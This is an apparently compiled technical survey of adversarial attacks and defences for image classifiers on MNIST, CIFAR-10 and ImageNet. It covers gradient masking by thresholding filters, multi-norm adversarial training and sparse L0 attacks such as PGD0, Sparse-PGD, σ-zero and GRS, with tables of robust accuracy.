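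ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) = α(x − 0.3) if x is above 0.3, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the pixel's value and α is a positive constant. In one of the MIT networks, Tramèr and Boneh found two filters of this form and a third with 0.7 in place of 0.3.

These filters emerged from training, and they suit MNIST, where most pixels are fully black (0) or fully white (1) and small changes to a black pixel carry no information about the digit. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that simply rounding every pixel to black or white gives nearly as much L∞ robustness.

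For α = 1, the table shows the filter's output for one background pixel at three brightness levels, along with the slope, which is how fast the output rises as the pixel gets brighter.

| Pixel value | Filter output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

With an L1 radius of 10, an attacker can raise 20 background pixels from 0 to 0.5 and switch the filter on at each of them. But the filter's slope is zero at 0, so its gradient doesn't show which 20 pixels to choose. The slope is still zero at 0.2, so an attack that has raised the right pixel that far gets no gradient from the filter for raising it further. The other 29 filters contribute a small gradient, but it is mostly unrelated to the three filters that matter. SLIDE moves the pixels with the largest gradients, so it probably uses most of its budget on the white strokes, where the filters are already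 on.

Random restarts don't solve this. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random point in an L1 ball of radius 10 changes each pixel by only about 0.013 on average. The chance that it raises a given black pixel above 0.3 is less than one in a billion.

Tramèr and Boneh also plotted the loss on two test images along two directions, one found by PGD and the other by a gradient-free attack. The directions were at right angles, and the loss surface was flat at first and then rose abruptly.

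### Why L∞ attacks avoid the problem

Under an L∞ limit of 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, where the filters still output zero. A white pixel can fall only to 0.7, where the filters with a threshold of 0.3 are still on and the one with a threshold of 0.7 has just reached zero. So for black and white pixels, no filter switches on or off partway through the allowed range. The zero slope at a black pixel is accurate because brightening the pixel within the limit does not change the filters' output.

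Thresholding is therefore a real defence against L∞ attacks, and the gradient is misleading only when individual pixels can change by more than 0.3. Li and colleagues suggested in 2018 that L∞ training makes gradients small. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this doesn't explain why gradient attacks still work well under L∞. On their network, PGD reduced accuracy to 91.1%, while a gradient-free L∞ attack reduced it only to 98.5%.

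CIFAR-10 photographs have many intermediate colours, so a fixed threshold would discard information the network needs. This is probably why the pair's L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network shows no such masking. Its accuracy was 19.4% under SLIDE and 52.7% under the Pointwise Attack.

### How much robustness was real

The next table gives Tramèr and Boneh's results, in per cent, for six MNIST networks on 1,000 test images. The "all" columns count an image as correct only if it survived every attack they tried in that norm, including one or two not listed here.

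| Trained against | SLIDE (L1) | Pointwise (L1) | All L1 | PGD (L2) | Boundary (L2) | All L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 13.0 | 72.1 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 31.0 | 8.5 |
| L∞ | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| L1 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| L2 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| All three, average loss | 66.3 | 68.6 | 53.9 | 77.7 | 64.6 | 58.3 |
| All three, highest loss | 72.1 | 69.6 | 62.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

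L∞ training raised L1 accuracy from 13.0% to 66.9% when measured with SLIDE alone, but accuracy under all the L1 attacks together barely changed, going from 12.4% to 12.1%.

Schott and colleagues had already found that small L2 and L0 changes fooled the L∞-trained network from MIT about as easily as an undefended one, and called this overfitting to L∞. Tramèr and Boneh consider the term unfair, since the network does exactly what it was trained to do. Later, *Square Attack* (2019) reported that a single run of its attack reduced the network's accuracy to nearly zero at an L2 radius of 2.5, even though the network had seemed robust to PGD at a radius of 4.5.

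This doesn't strictly contradict the universality claim, which covers only attacks that use gradients. But part of the claim's appeal was that any harmful changes PGD missed would be hard to find, and here simple searches found them easily.

### Training against three norms at once

To address this, Tramèr and Boneh trained two networks against L1 and L2 attacks as well as L∞. As on CIFAR-10, they trained one on the average of the three losses and the other on the highest loss for each image. When the attacker could choose any of the three norms for each image, the networks' accuracy was only 49.9% and 52.4%.

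Both networks had learned thresholding filters. These filters lower the L∞ loss by making the network more robust, but they lower the measured L1 and L2 losses by removing the gradients that the training attacks use. Gradient descent on the weights can't distinguish between the two effects. If training uses only the highest of the three losses, the network also trains mostly on L∞ attacks, because a masked L1 or L2 attack rarely produces the highest loss.

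This is what Tramèr and Boneh mean when they write that training can minimise its loss through gradient masking. As evidence, they point out that the L∞-trained network does better against L2 PGD (78.1%) than the network trained on L2 PGD (74.7%). Thresholding would therefore have been a better solution by the measure that L2 training tries to improve, but L2 training happened to settle on a worse one that gave real robustness.

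They make the same claim about L1, but their accuracies clearly support it only for L2. Under SLIDE, the L∞-trained network scored 66.9% and the L1-trained one 78.6%. The L1 claim may still be true, because loss and accuracy can rank networks differently.

Some of the shortfall under the union probably comes from a real conflict between norms. Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict exists for a simple artificial dataset. Each input has one strong feature, +1 or −1, which usually matches the label, and many faint features that lean slightly towards the label on average. A small L∞ change can make all the faint features lean the other way, and an L1 change of 2 can flip the strong one. A positive input after the L∞ attack then looks just like a negative input after the L1 attack. A classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong, so its average accuracy under the two attacks can't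 exceed 50%.

The conflict between L1 and L∞ robustness is smaller on real images than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the better of two networks trained on L1 and L∞ attacks kept 61.1% accuracy against both, 5.1 points below the 66.2% it could have reached without any conflict. On MNIST the equivalent figures are 52.4% and 71.8%, a gap of 19.4 points. Masking probably accounts for much of the difference between the two gaps.

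### Multi steepest descent

The networks trained on L1 or L2 attacks alone show that masking isn't inevitable on MNIST. When they were attacked in the norm they were trained on, the gradient attacks were stronger than the gradient-free ones, and all the attacks together lowered accuracy by at most three points more than SLIDE or PGD alone. Maini and colleagues found no thresholding filters in similar networks trained on L1 or L2 attacks.

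They also found a way to train on all three norms with less masking. The method is multi steepest descent (MSD), which they also used on CIFAR-10. From the current change δ, each round of its attack computes three candidates:

δₚ = Πₚ(δ + vₚ), for p = ∞, 2 and 1

where vₚ is the step for that norm and Πₚ is the projection onto that norm's ball. For L1 they use the denser step that moves 5 to 20 pixels. The attack keeps whichever candidate has the highest loss and starts the next round from there. One run can therefore switch between norms, and the finished change always lies in at least one of the three balls.

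The next table compares this with their versions of the two simpler strategies, at the radii Tramèr and Boneh used. Each attack had ten restarts in most cases.

| Trained against | PGD (L1) | Pointwise (L1) | All L1 | Union of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 61.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| All three, average loss | 66.5 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| All three, highest loss | 61.2 | 65.3 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
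| All three, MSD | 70.4 | 70.7 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

MSD leads by 16 points on the union, and its accuracy under the Pointwise Attack is no longer lower than under L1 PGD. The MSD network may still have some masking. On the L1-trained network, the Pointwise Attack was much weaker than PGD (89.1% accuracy against 74.6%), but on the MSD network the two attacks are nearly tied, which suggests that PGD is missing more adversarial examples than it should.

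The simpler strategies also needed more adjustments to their training. Training of the highest-loss network had to stop after four epochs, because further training favoured L∞ robustness and left it vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. The average-loss network needed a larger L1 radius of 12. Across a wide search of training settings, nearly all the networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks alone, and the Pointwise Attack caused most of the drop below that level. With that attack included, about 40% of the MSD runs stayed above 50% accuracy, while only 10% of the highest-loss runs got above 40%.

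Changing the relative step sizes in MSD reduced the number of thresholding filters and improved accuracy under the Pointwise Attack, but the same change barely affected the other two strategies. This fits the account of masking above, but Maini and colleagues warn that the number of filters doesn't consistently predict masking. Some networks with more thresholding filters did better against gradient-free attacks.

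They also report 65.2% for the same MSD network in an imitation of Tramèr and Boneh's tests, compared with 52.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's best network. The comparison favours MSD because the imitation uses no restarts, whereas Tramèr and Boneh ran their gradient attacks with 40.

Work on several norms has since moved mostly to CIFAR-10 and to training methods that are stronger or need less compute. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one norm at random for each batch of images and attacks in that norm with Auto-PGD, so it doesn't have to run every attack on every image. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy so far for its setting, measured with AutoAttack in all three norms. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" differently, for the average of the L∞ and L2 accuracies, which can never be lower than the accuracy against an attacker who chooses between the two norms.

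### Telling a poor step from a missing gradient

When a network resists a gradient attack, one useful test is to keep the gradient and change the steps. l1-APGD exposed the weakness of the CIFAR-10 network trained with SLIDE this way, which showed that the gradient was informative and SLIDE's steps were the problem. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, the L2 results suggest that the gradient is the problem. PGD left accuracy 64 points higher than the Boundary Attack did, even though L2 steps don't have the difficulties of L1 steps.

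A different loss can restore a gradient that has vanished through rounding, so changing the loss separates this case from other missing gradients. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this problem in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They had trained the networks without any defence, yet PGD and Auto-PGD failed on some images even when the change to the image could be any size. An unlimited attacker can turn a blank bubble into a filled one, so accuracy should have been zero. Rounding had set the gradients to zero, and a loss based on the difference between the network's two output scores fixed this.

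A new loss can't do the same for a thresholding filter. The gradient that reaches a pixel through the filter is multiplied by the filter's slope, so where the slope is zero, that gradient is zero for any loss. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which uses a different loss, left accuracy at 78.4%, almost the same as PGD.

A gradient-free attack is the most direct check for gradient masking, but it has to change the image enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the network's outputs at slightly altered images. SPSA was weaker on all but one type of model, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the others don't mask their gradients. However, SPSA altered the images by at most 0.001 to make each estimate. On an MNIST network with a threshold at 0.3, such an estimate would be as close to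 zero as the gradient. The Pointwise Attack avoids this problem by setting pixels to black or white.

Adversarial examples made on another network provide a further check for masking. According to *Fluently Lying* (2026), the main sign of masking is that these transferred examples do more harm than a direct attack using the network's own gradients. Testing only one trained copy may miss the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) finds that masking appears in some runs of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, but not in others with identical settings. In the affected runs, Square Attack was stronger than PGD.

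### A 2026 case

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. The network picks a class, half the time completely at random, and training makes that choice more likely if it was right. On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's accuracy under L2 PGD with radius 7 (fourteen times the usual 0.5) from 5.00% to 55.77%, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by about two points.

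The gain disappeared when adversarial examples were transferred from an ordinarily trained network of the same design. At the same L2 radius, these examples reduced the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%. Under Square Attack, the two networks scored 11.6% and 11.96%. The transfer result is better evidence because Square Attack used an L∞ limit, where the networks' accuracy had differed little even under plain PGD.

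This network's gradients were unstable as well as small, unlike those of the MNIST network. They often pointed in nearly unrelated or opposing directions from one PGD step to the next, while the ordinary network's gradients stayed closely aligned. Zou and colleagues recognise that the harmful changes still exist and are only harder to find by following gradients.

They recommend combining reward training with adversarial training, which raised accuracy under Square Attack to 32.41%, from 19.55% with adversarial training alone. But PGD overstates the robustness of this network too. Its accuracy was 48.63% under PGD and 22.56% on examples transferred from an adversarially trained network. A transfer attack also takes little time to prepare. The ordinary network took about 20 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and the reward-trained one took about five hours.

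## Searching for the worst few pixels under an L0 limit

On the MNIST networks, filters in the first layer kept gradient attacks from finding harmful changes. Under an L0 limit, gradient attacks have trouble even on networks without such filters, because the attacker has to choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them. Choosing pixels is a discrete decision, and a gradient only describes the effect of small changes.

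The choice of search method greatly affects how far accuracy falls. On one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 20 changed pixels, the direct adaptation of PGD reduced accuracy to 39.8%, and a later gradient attack reduced it to 17.9%.

### A threat set with gaps

Most L0 attacks on images limit the number of pixels changed. A pixel counts once whether one or all three of its colour values change, and its new colour can be anything within the pixel range.

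A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The L1, L2 and L∞ balls are convex, and stay convex when the pixel range cuts off part of them, but an L0 set is not convex. Suppose an attacker may change only one of two grey pixels. The changes (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) are both allowed, but their average, (0.2, 0.2), alters two pixels. With a limit of 20 pixels, the average of two allowed changes can alter 40.

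In a convex set, an attack can move gradually from any allowed change to a better one. An L0 set is made up of many pieces, one for each choice of pixels, which meet only where some of the changes are zero. An attack that has already changed as many pixels as the limit allows can therefore replace one pixel with another either by gradually returning the old pixel to its original colour first, losing whatever it gained there, or by swapping the two in a single jump.

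Trying every set of pixels is infeasible. There are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 10²⁵ years. The search would also have to try different colours for each set. Even if each colour value can only be 0 or 1, there are about 10¹⁸ ways to colour 20 pixels.

### PGD0 and the frozen choice of pixels

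Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, kept the PGD loop and replaced the projection. Their attack, PGD0, repeats

x(t+1) = Pₖ( x(t) + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁ )

where η is the step size and Pₖ projects onto the images that differ from the original in at most k pixels and respect the pixel range.

This projection is easy to compute exactly, even though the set isn't convex. Let xᵢ be the original colour of pixel i, zᵢ the colour that the gradient step proposes, and cᵢ the proposed colour after clipping. Changing the pixel, instead of leaving it alone, reduces the squared distance to the proposed image by

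φᵢ = ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖² − ‖zᵢ − cᵢ‖²

The projection changes the k pixels with the largest φ and restores the rest. If no proposed colour leaves the pixel range, this keeps the k largest changes, but clipping can alter the order. A grey pixel that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has a φ of 0.16. One that starts at 0.8 with a proposed value of 1.5 has a φ of 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24, so it ranks higher even though clipping limits its change to 0.2.

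The larger problem is that the attack can get stuck on the same pixels. Suppose the limit is one pixel, the current change is (0.9, 0), and the gradient step adds 0.3 to the second pixel. The projection turns (0.9, 0.3) back into (0.9, 0), so the next round starts from the same image with the same gradient and ends the same way. This happens even if the second pixel is a much better choice, because the projection keeps the largest change regardless of its effect on the loss. It also discards the 0.3 each time, so the second pixel never builds up a change large enough to be kept.

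A long enough step can let a new pixel replace one that has already been changed, and the published steps are long. For training, Croce and Hein used η = 30000/255, or about 118, and later evaluations used 120000/255, or about 471. Spread over 3,072 values, these steps move each value by an average of 0.04 and 0.15. With the longer step, a value whose gradient is about six times the average moves by 0.9, which can be enough to displace an existing change. Pixels with smaller gradients still can't do so, however many rounds the attack runs, so a long step mostly favours pixels whose gradients are extreme at the current image.

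Croce and Hein presented PGD0 as a faster alternative to CornerSearch, their gradient-free attack. When each attack could change ten pixels, an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 7.0% accuracy under PGD0 and 2.2% under CornerSearch. The gap was far larger on the MIT group's L∞-trained MNIST network, which has thresholding filters. With 15 pixels, that network kept 60.0% accuracy under PGD0 and 0.0% under CornerSearch.

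### Searching without gradients

CornerSearch first tries changing each pixel, one at a time, to each of the eight extreme colours, in which every colour value is 0 or 1. This takes 8,192 runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image. It ranks these changes by how far they push the network towards a wrong answer, then combines changes drawn at random from the top 100, with a bias towards the best, and allows more pixels until a combination works. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the median image needed only two changed pixels. The running time grows with the number of pixels in the image. CornerSearch took about 16 minutes on an ImageNet image, compared with 13 seconds for PGD0 with one fixed limit on the number of changed pixels.

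*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) needs no initial survey. It picks k pixels at random and gives them random extreme colours, then repeatedly swaps some of them for other random pixels, keeping a swap only if the loss improves. It swaps up to 80% of the chosen pixels at first, and fewer as the run continues. Every candidate is an allowed image, so no projection is needed, and a swap moves directly from one piece of the threat set to another.

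On two undefended ImageNet networks with a limit of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, PGD0 reduced accuracy to 13.0% and 18.8%, and Sparse-RS reduced it to 1.8% and 4.2%. Croce and colleagues observe that PGD estimates robustness accurately under L∞ and L2 limits but not under L0, and they attribute this to the discrete structure of the L0 set. They also retested two MNIST models that Schott and colleagues had built to be robust without adversarial training. With 12 pixels and 100 test images, the Pointwise Attack had left 69% and 77% accuracy, while Sparse-RS left 45% and 49%, so a gradient-free attack can also overestimate robustness.

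*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses an idealised case to explain how random swaps can succeed among 10⁴¹ choices. In this case, 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful, each contributes equally, and the attack succeeds once its 20 pixels include ten helpful ones. Drawing 20 pixels at random works about once in 70 million attempts. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping only the improvements takes about 300 steps on average, because the search never discards a helpful pixel it has found. Real pixels interact, so these numbers don't apply directly to real attacks. But near the images that such a search visits, the paper found that the effect of a swap was close to the sum of the effects of removing one pixel and adding the other.

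### Sparse-PGD

Gradient attacks could also choose pixels better than PGD0 does. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, split the change δ into two parts:

δ = p ⊙ m

The magnitudes p hold a proposed change for every colour value in the image. The mask m is 1 for each pixel the attack changes and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies p and m entry by entry. SAIF, an attack from 2022, had already split the perturbation this way, but it updated both parts with Frank–Wolfe steps.

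The magnitudes only have to respect the pixel range, which limits each value separately. Sparse-PGD can therefore update them with the sign step from L∞ attacks, moving each value by 0.25. The mask is harder, because nobody can take a small gradient step from 0 to 1. Zhong and Liu give each pixel a continuous score m̃ that stands in for its mask entry. Each round updates these scores by

m̃ ← m̃ + β · g / ‖g‖₂

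and then sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere. The step length β is 8 for a CIFAR-10 image, so a typical score moves by about 0.25.

Selecting the top k has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged. Zhong and Liu ignore the selection when they compute g. For each pixel, they multiply the gradient of the loss by the stored magnitude, then by the slope of the sigmoid, a smooth function that maps the score to between 0 and 1. The product of gradient and magnitude is a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the attack switched that pixel on.

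Because the scores persist from round to round, the choice of pixels doesn't get stuck as it does in PGD0. Suppose again that the limit is one pixel and the two scores are 1.0 and 0.2. If each round adds 0.3 to the second score and nothing to the first, the second score reaches 1.1 after three rounds, and the mask switches to the second pixel. PGD0 would discard the 0.3 after each round and stay on the first pixel.

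There are two versions of the attack, which differ in how they update the magnitudes:

- The projected version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so only the k selected pixels get new colours. Zhong and Liu consider it better at exploitation, meaning that it refines the current choice.
- The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of the scores instead, so every pixel gets a new colour. They consider it better at exploration, since a pixel that enters the mask later already has a suitable colour.

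Sigmoid values are always positive and the step uses only the gradient's sign, so this weighting doesn't change the unprojected step. That step moves every stored colour value by 0.25 in the direction that raises the loss.

The mask can still get stuck, because it changes only when the order of the scores changes. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the mask has stayed the same for three rounds, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores and keeps the magnitudes.

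Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time and tested each version on a network trained with Fast-EG-l1, using a limit of 20 pixels. PGD0 without restarts left 49.4% accuracy. Splitting the perturbation into magnitudes and a mask, without continuous scores, weakened the attack and left 58.0%. Adding the scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding random reinitialisation lowered it to 18.1%. The gain therefore came from the better search over pixels.

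### Sparse-AutoAttack and the gap between attacks

For evaluation, Zhong and Liu combine both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in a suite called Sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack gets 10,000 iterations and runs only on the images the earlier attacks failed to break. Zhong and Liu left out the adaptive step sizes and special loss function of the original AutoAttack because they didn't help under an L0 limit.

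The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with 20 changed pixels, for networks trained without L0 attacks. CornerSearch ran on 1,000 test images and the other attacks on all 10,000.

| Trained against | Unaltered images | PGD0 | CornerSearch | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
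| L∞ attacks | 84.6 | 21.4 | 27.8 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| L2 attacks | 89.8 | 17.2 | 30.4 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| L1 attacks (l1-APGD) | 80.7 | 39.8 | 32.3 | 25.0 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| L1 attacks (Fast-EG-l1) | 76.2 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 16.8 |

On the network trained with l1-APGD, PGD0 overstates robust accuracy by 22.9 points compared with the full suite. Lack of computation doesn't explain the gap, because PGD0 took about 15,000 steps per image, with 300 steps and five restarts against the correct class and each of nine wrong classes. The problem is hard to see on undefended networks, because almost any attack can fool them by changing 20 pixels.

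PGD0 and Sparse-PGD both use the loss and its gradient, but Sparse-PGD is much stronger, even against networks that weren't trained to resist either attack. So if PGD0 is the L0 version of PGD, the claim that no other first-order attack does much better than PGD is false under an L0 limit.

Sparse-RS did better than Sparse-PGD on the L∞-trained networks and worse on those trained against L1 or L2 attacks. Zhong and Liu attribute the L∞ result to gradient masking, which they find across sparse attacks in general. Running both kinds of attack lowers robust accuracy further, but only by one to two points on the adversarially trained networks in the table. When Sparse-RS had fewer than about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD was much stronger. This matters for adversarial training, where each image gets only a few iterations.

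Gradients help more when the main difficulty is choosing the colours. Zhong and Liu also let each attack change a single row of an image, by replacing the scores for pixels with scores for rows. Sparse-RS reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 22.5%, while the projected Sparse-PGD reduced it to 1.0%. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 rows to choose from, so most of the difficulty is probably in setting the row's 96 colour values.

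### σ-zero

The attacks above use a fixed pixel limit. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, search instead for the smallest number of changed values that fools the network. They handle the count by relaxation, replacing it with a smooth function that has a gradient:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, close to the full count of 1, while a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack uses gradients to minimize a loss plus this sum divided by the number of values in the image. The loss falls to zero once the network gives a wrong answer, so the attack mostly works on fooling the network until then and on reducing the count afterwards.

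The smooth function alone tends to leave many tiny changes, so σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the image fools the network, to remove more changes, and falls when the image doesn't, to keep more of them.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with attacks that use fixed limits, giving the gradient attacks 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS 2,000. The limits apply to individual colour values, not whole pixels. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 50 values, σ-zero succeeded on 73.0% of images, the unprojected Sparse-PGD on 70.1%, Sparse-RS on 45.7% and PGD0 on 36.2%. These rates include images that the network already misclassified. σ-zero was the strongest attack in 17 of their 18 comparisons. The exception was on a network that Jiang and colleagues had trained against L1 attacks, where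 Sparse-PGD did slightly better.

The ranking changes when the limit is on whole pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the attacks on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with 10,000 iterations and a limit of 20 pixels. σ-zero left 18.8% to 37.1% accuracy, while Sparse-AutoAttack left 4.7% to 13.7%. This test puts σ-zero at a disadvantage. Once an attack has changed one colour value of a pixel, changing the other two doesn't add to the pixel count, but σ-zero counts every value separately and so still favours leaving them unchanged.

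Other recent methods also avoid keeping only the largest changes at every step. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) presents a method that needed to change about 11 pixels on average across 100 MNIST images, compared with 17 for a method that cuts off small changes directly. The same penalty approach needed 29 with a different solver, so its advantage depends heavily on the solver. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the smoothed count to groups of pixels.

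### Using the gradient to propose and the loss to decide

Sparse-PGD accepts whatever its gradient step produces, while Sparse-RS checks every change but chooses blindly. The newest of these attacks, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), comes from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* and combines the two approaches. It always has k changed pixels, and each round swaps some of them:

1. Compute the gradient g of the attacker's loss at the current image.
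2. For each unchanged pixel, pick the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient favour, and predict how much the loss would rise. With c running over the three colour values, the prediction is Σ max(g_c(1 − x_c), −g_c x_c).
3. For each pixel already changed, predict how much the loss would fall if it went back to its original colour.
4. Draw pixels to add and pixels to drop at random, favouring those with the best predictions. The draw follows the predictions more closely for drops than for additions.
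5. Run the network on the new image, and keep the swap only if the loss has really improved. Until a swap succeeds, don't propose the same pixels again.

For example, if a colour value is 0.2 and its gradient is 2, raising the value to 1 has a predicted gain of 1.6. If the gradient is −2 instead, lowering the value to 0 has a predicted gain of 0.4.

The final check is necessary because a whole-pixel change is too large for a linear prediction to be reliable. The paper proves that the error for one colour pixel is at most 3λ/2, where λ measures how fast the gradient changes as that pixel's colour changes. PGD can usually reduce this kind of error by taking smaller steps, but a swap can't be made smaller.

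On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the gradient's prediction of the effect of adding a pixel and the actual effect was only 0.10 to 0.28. On one ImageNet network, the top 0.1% of pixels by predicted gain were predicted to lower the margin, the network's lead for the correct class, by 0.074 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.020. The gradient's sign was more useful. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the colour it indicated was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

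The table gives robust accuracies in per cent after 10,000 iterations of each attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the better of the two versions on each network.

| Network | Pixels | PGD0 | σ-zero | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained ResNet-18 | 20 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
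| CIFAR-10, L2-trained ResNet-18 | 20 | 15.1 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained transformer | 50 | 55.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained ResNet-50 | 50 | 29.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

GRS alone roughly matches or beats the suite of three attacks on most of these networks. On the L2-trained ResNet-18, it did worse than the suite but took 139 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 699 seconds for running all three attacks on every image.

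Most of GRS's strength comes from checking the loss before accepting a swap. When it accepted every proposed swap, accuracy on the L∞-trained ResNet-18 rose from 5.0% to 25.6%, making it a weaker attack than PGD0. Replacing gradient guidance with random choices weakened it much less. In an earlier version of GRS, choosing the pixels uniformly at random raised accuracy on that network from 5.3% to 6.1%, and choosing the colours at random raised it to 6.5%. Fixing the order of pixels early also weakens an attack. GreedyPixel, which ranks the pixels only once, by their gradients on the original image, left accuracy at 50.5%.

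Accuracy falls further, to 4.2% on the L∞-trained ResNet-18 and 3.9% on the L2-trained one, if an image counts as broken when either GRS or Sparse-AutoAttack succeeds. Each attack therefore misses some harmful changes that the other finds.

### How L1 and L0 sets relate

Because no colour value can change by more than 1, a change to k values always fits in an L1 ball of radius k. A pixel has three values, so changing 20 pixels can give an L1 norm of up to 60. The usual L1 radius of 12 is guaranteed to cover changes to at most four pixels.

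That L1 ball also contains changes that no tight L0 limit allows. A budget of 12, spread evenly, can shift all 3,072 values by about 0.004, or one brightness level on a 0-to-255 scale. The 20-pixel threat set and the usual L1 threat set overlap, but neither contains the other.

L0 and L1 sets are closely related. For an image in which every value is 0 or 1, the weighted averages of all allowed changes to at most k values form exactly the L1 ball of radius k within the pixel range. An L1 attack can move smoothly through these averages, which is why the L1 projection is better behaved, but most of them change too many values for the L0 limit.

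The worst change within an L1 limit may be much denser for a network than for a linear loss, because a network's loss is curved. For a linear loss, the worst change is sparse, with about 25 changed values at radius 12, which is why people often expect L1 attacks to be sparse. Zhong and Liu cite Jiang and colleagues' finding that l1-AutoAttack fools networks with dense changes that SLIDE misses. In Cinà and colleagues' tests, the L1-based attack EAD changed a median of 800 values to fool the L1-trained network, while σ-zero changed 32.

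The number of changed values also depends on the search method and the network. Duhme and colleagues found that l1-APGD usually changed more values than the Frank–Wolfe attack they used to approximate L1. Both attacks changed more values when the network had been adversarially trained.

Running an L1 attack and then deleting its smaller changes is therefore a poor L0 attack, since the deleted changes may have contributed much of the attack's effect. SparseFool uses the L1 norm as a substitute for L0. When Zhong and Liu cut its changes to 20 pixels, the l1-APGD-trained network kept 65.4% accuracy.

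L1 training gives some protection against sparse changes that fit within its radius. Croce and colleagues used Sparse-RS to attack Croce and Hein's L1-trained network, allowing changes to up to 24 colour values or up to 24 whole pixels. With 24 colour values, the network kept 61.7% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for an L2-trained network. On a mid-grey image, 24 such changes have an L1 norm of at most 12, the radius used in training. With 24 whole pixels, the norm can be three times as large, and accuracy fell to 19.0% for the L1-trained network and 14.3% for the L2-trained one.

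## Training against sparse attacks and testing with stronger ones

PGD0 often picks the wrong pixels, so a network trained on it learns mostly from weak attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 20 changed pixels, one such network had 56.0% accuracy under PGD0 but only 2.4% under Sparse-AutoAttack, a suite of three attacks. Training on the stronger Sparse-PGD raised accuracy under the suite to as much as 61.7%, but that figure also overstates robustness.

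### Networks trained on PGD0

Early results on CIFAR-10 were promising. In 2019, Croce and Hein tested their PGD0-trained network on 500 images with a limit of ten pixels. Its accuracy was 54.8% under PGD0 and 46.0% under the gradient-free CornerSearch, far higher than an undefended network's. The gap between the two attacks was only about nine points, but on MNIST, with a limit of 15 pixels, it was about 35 points (74.6% under PGD0 and 39.8% under CornerSearch).

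Zhong and Liu later trained two new networks on PGD0 with the same settings, one in the ordinary way and one with TRADES, which trains the network to classify the unaltered image correctly and to give similar class probabilities for the attacked one. They also trained two networks on Sparse-PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 20 changed pixels.

| Trained on | Unaltered images | PGD0 | CornerSearch | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-AutoAttack |
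|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 77.5 | 56.0 | 16.5 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 21.6 | 2.4 |
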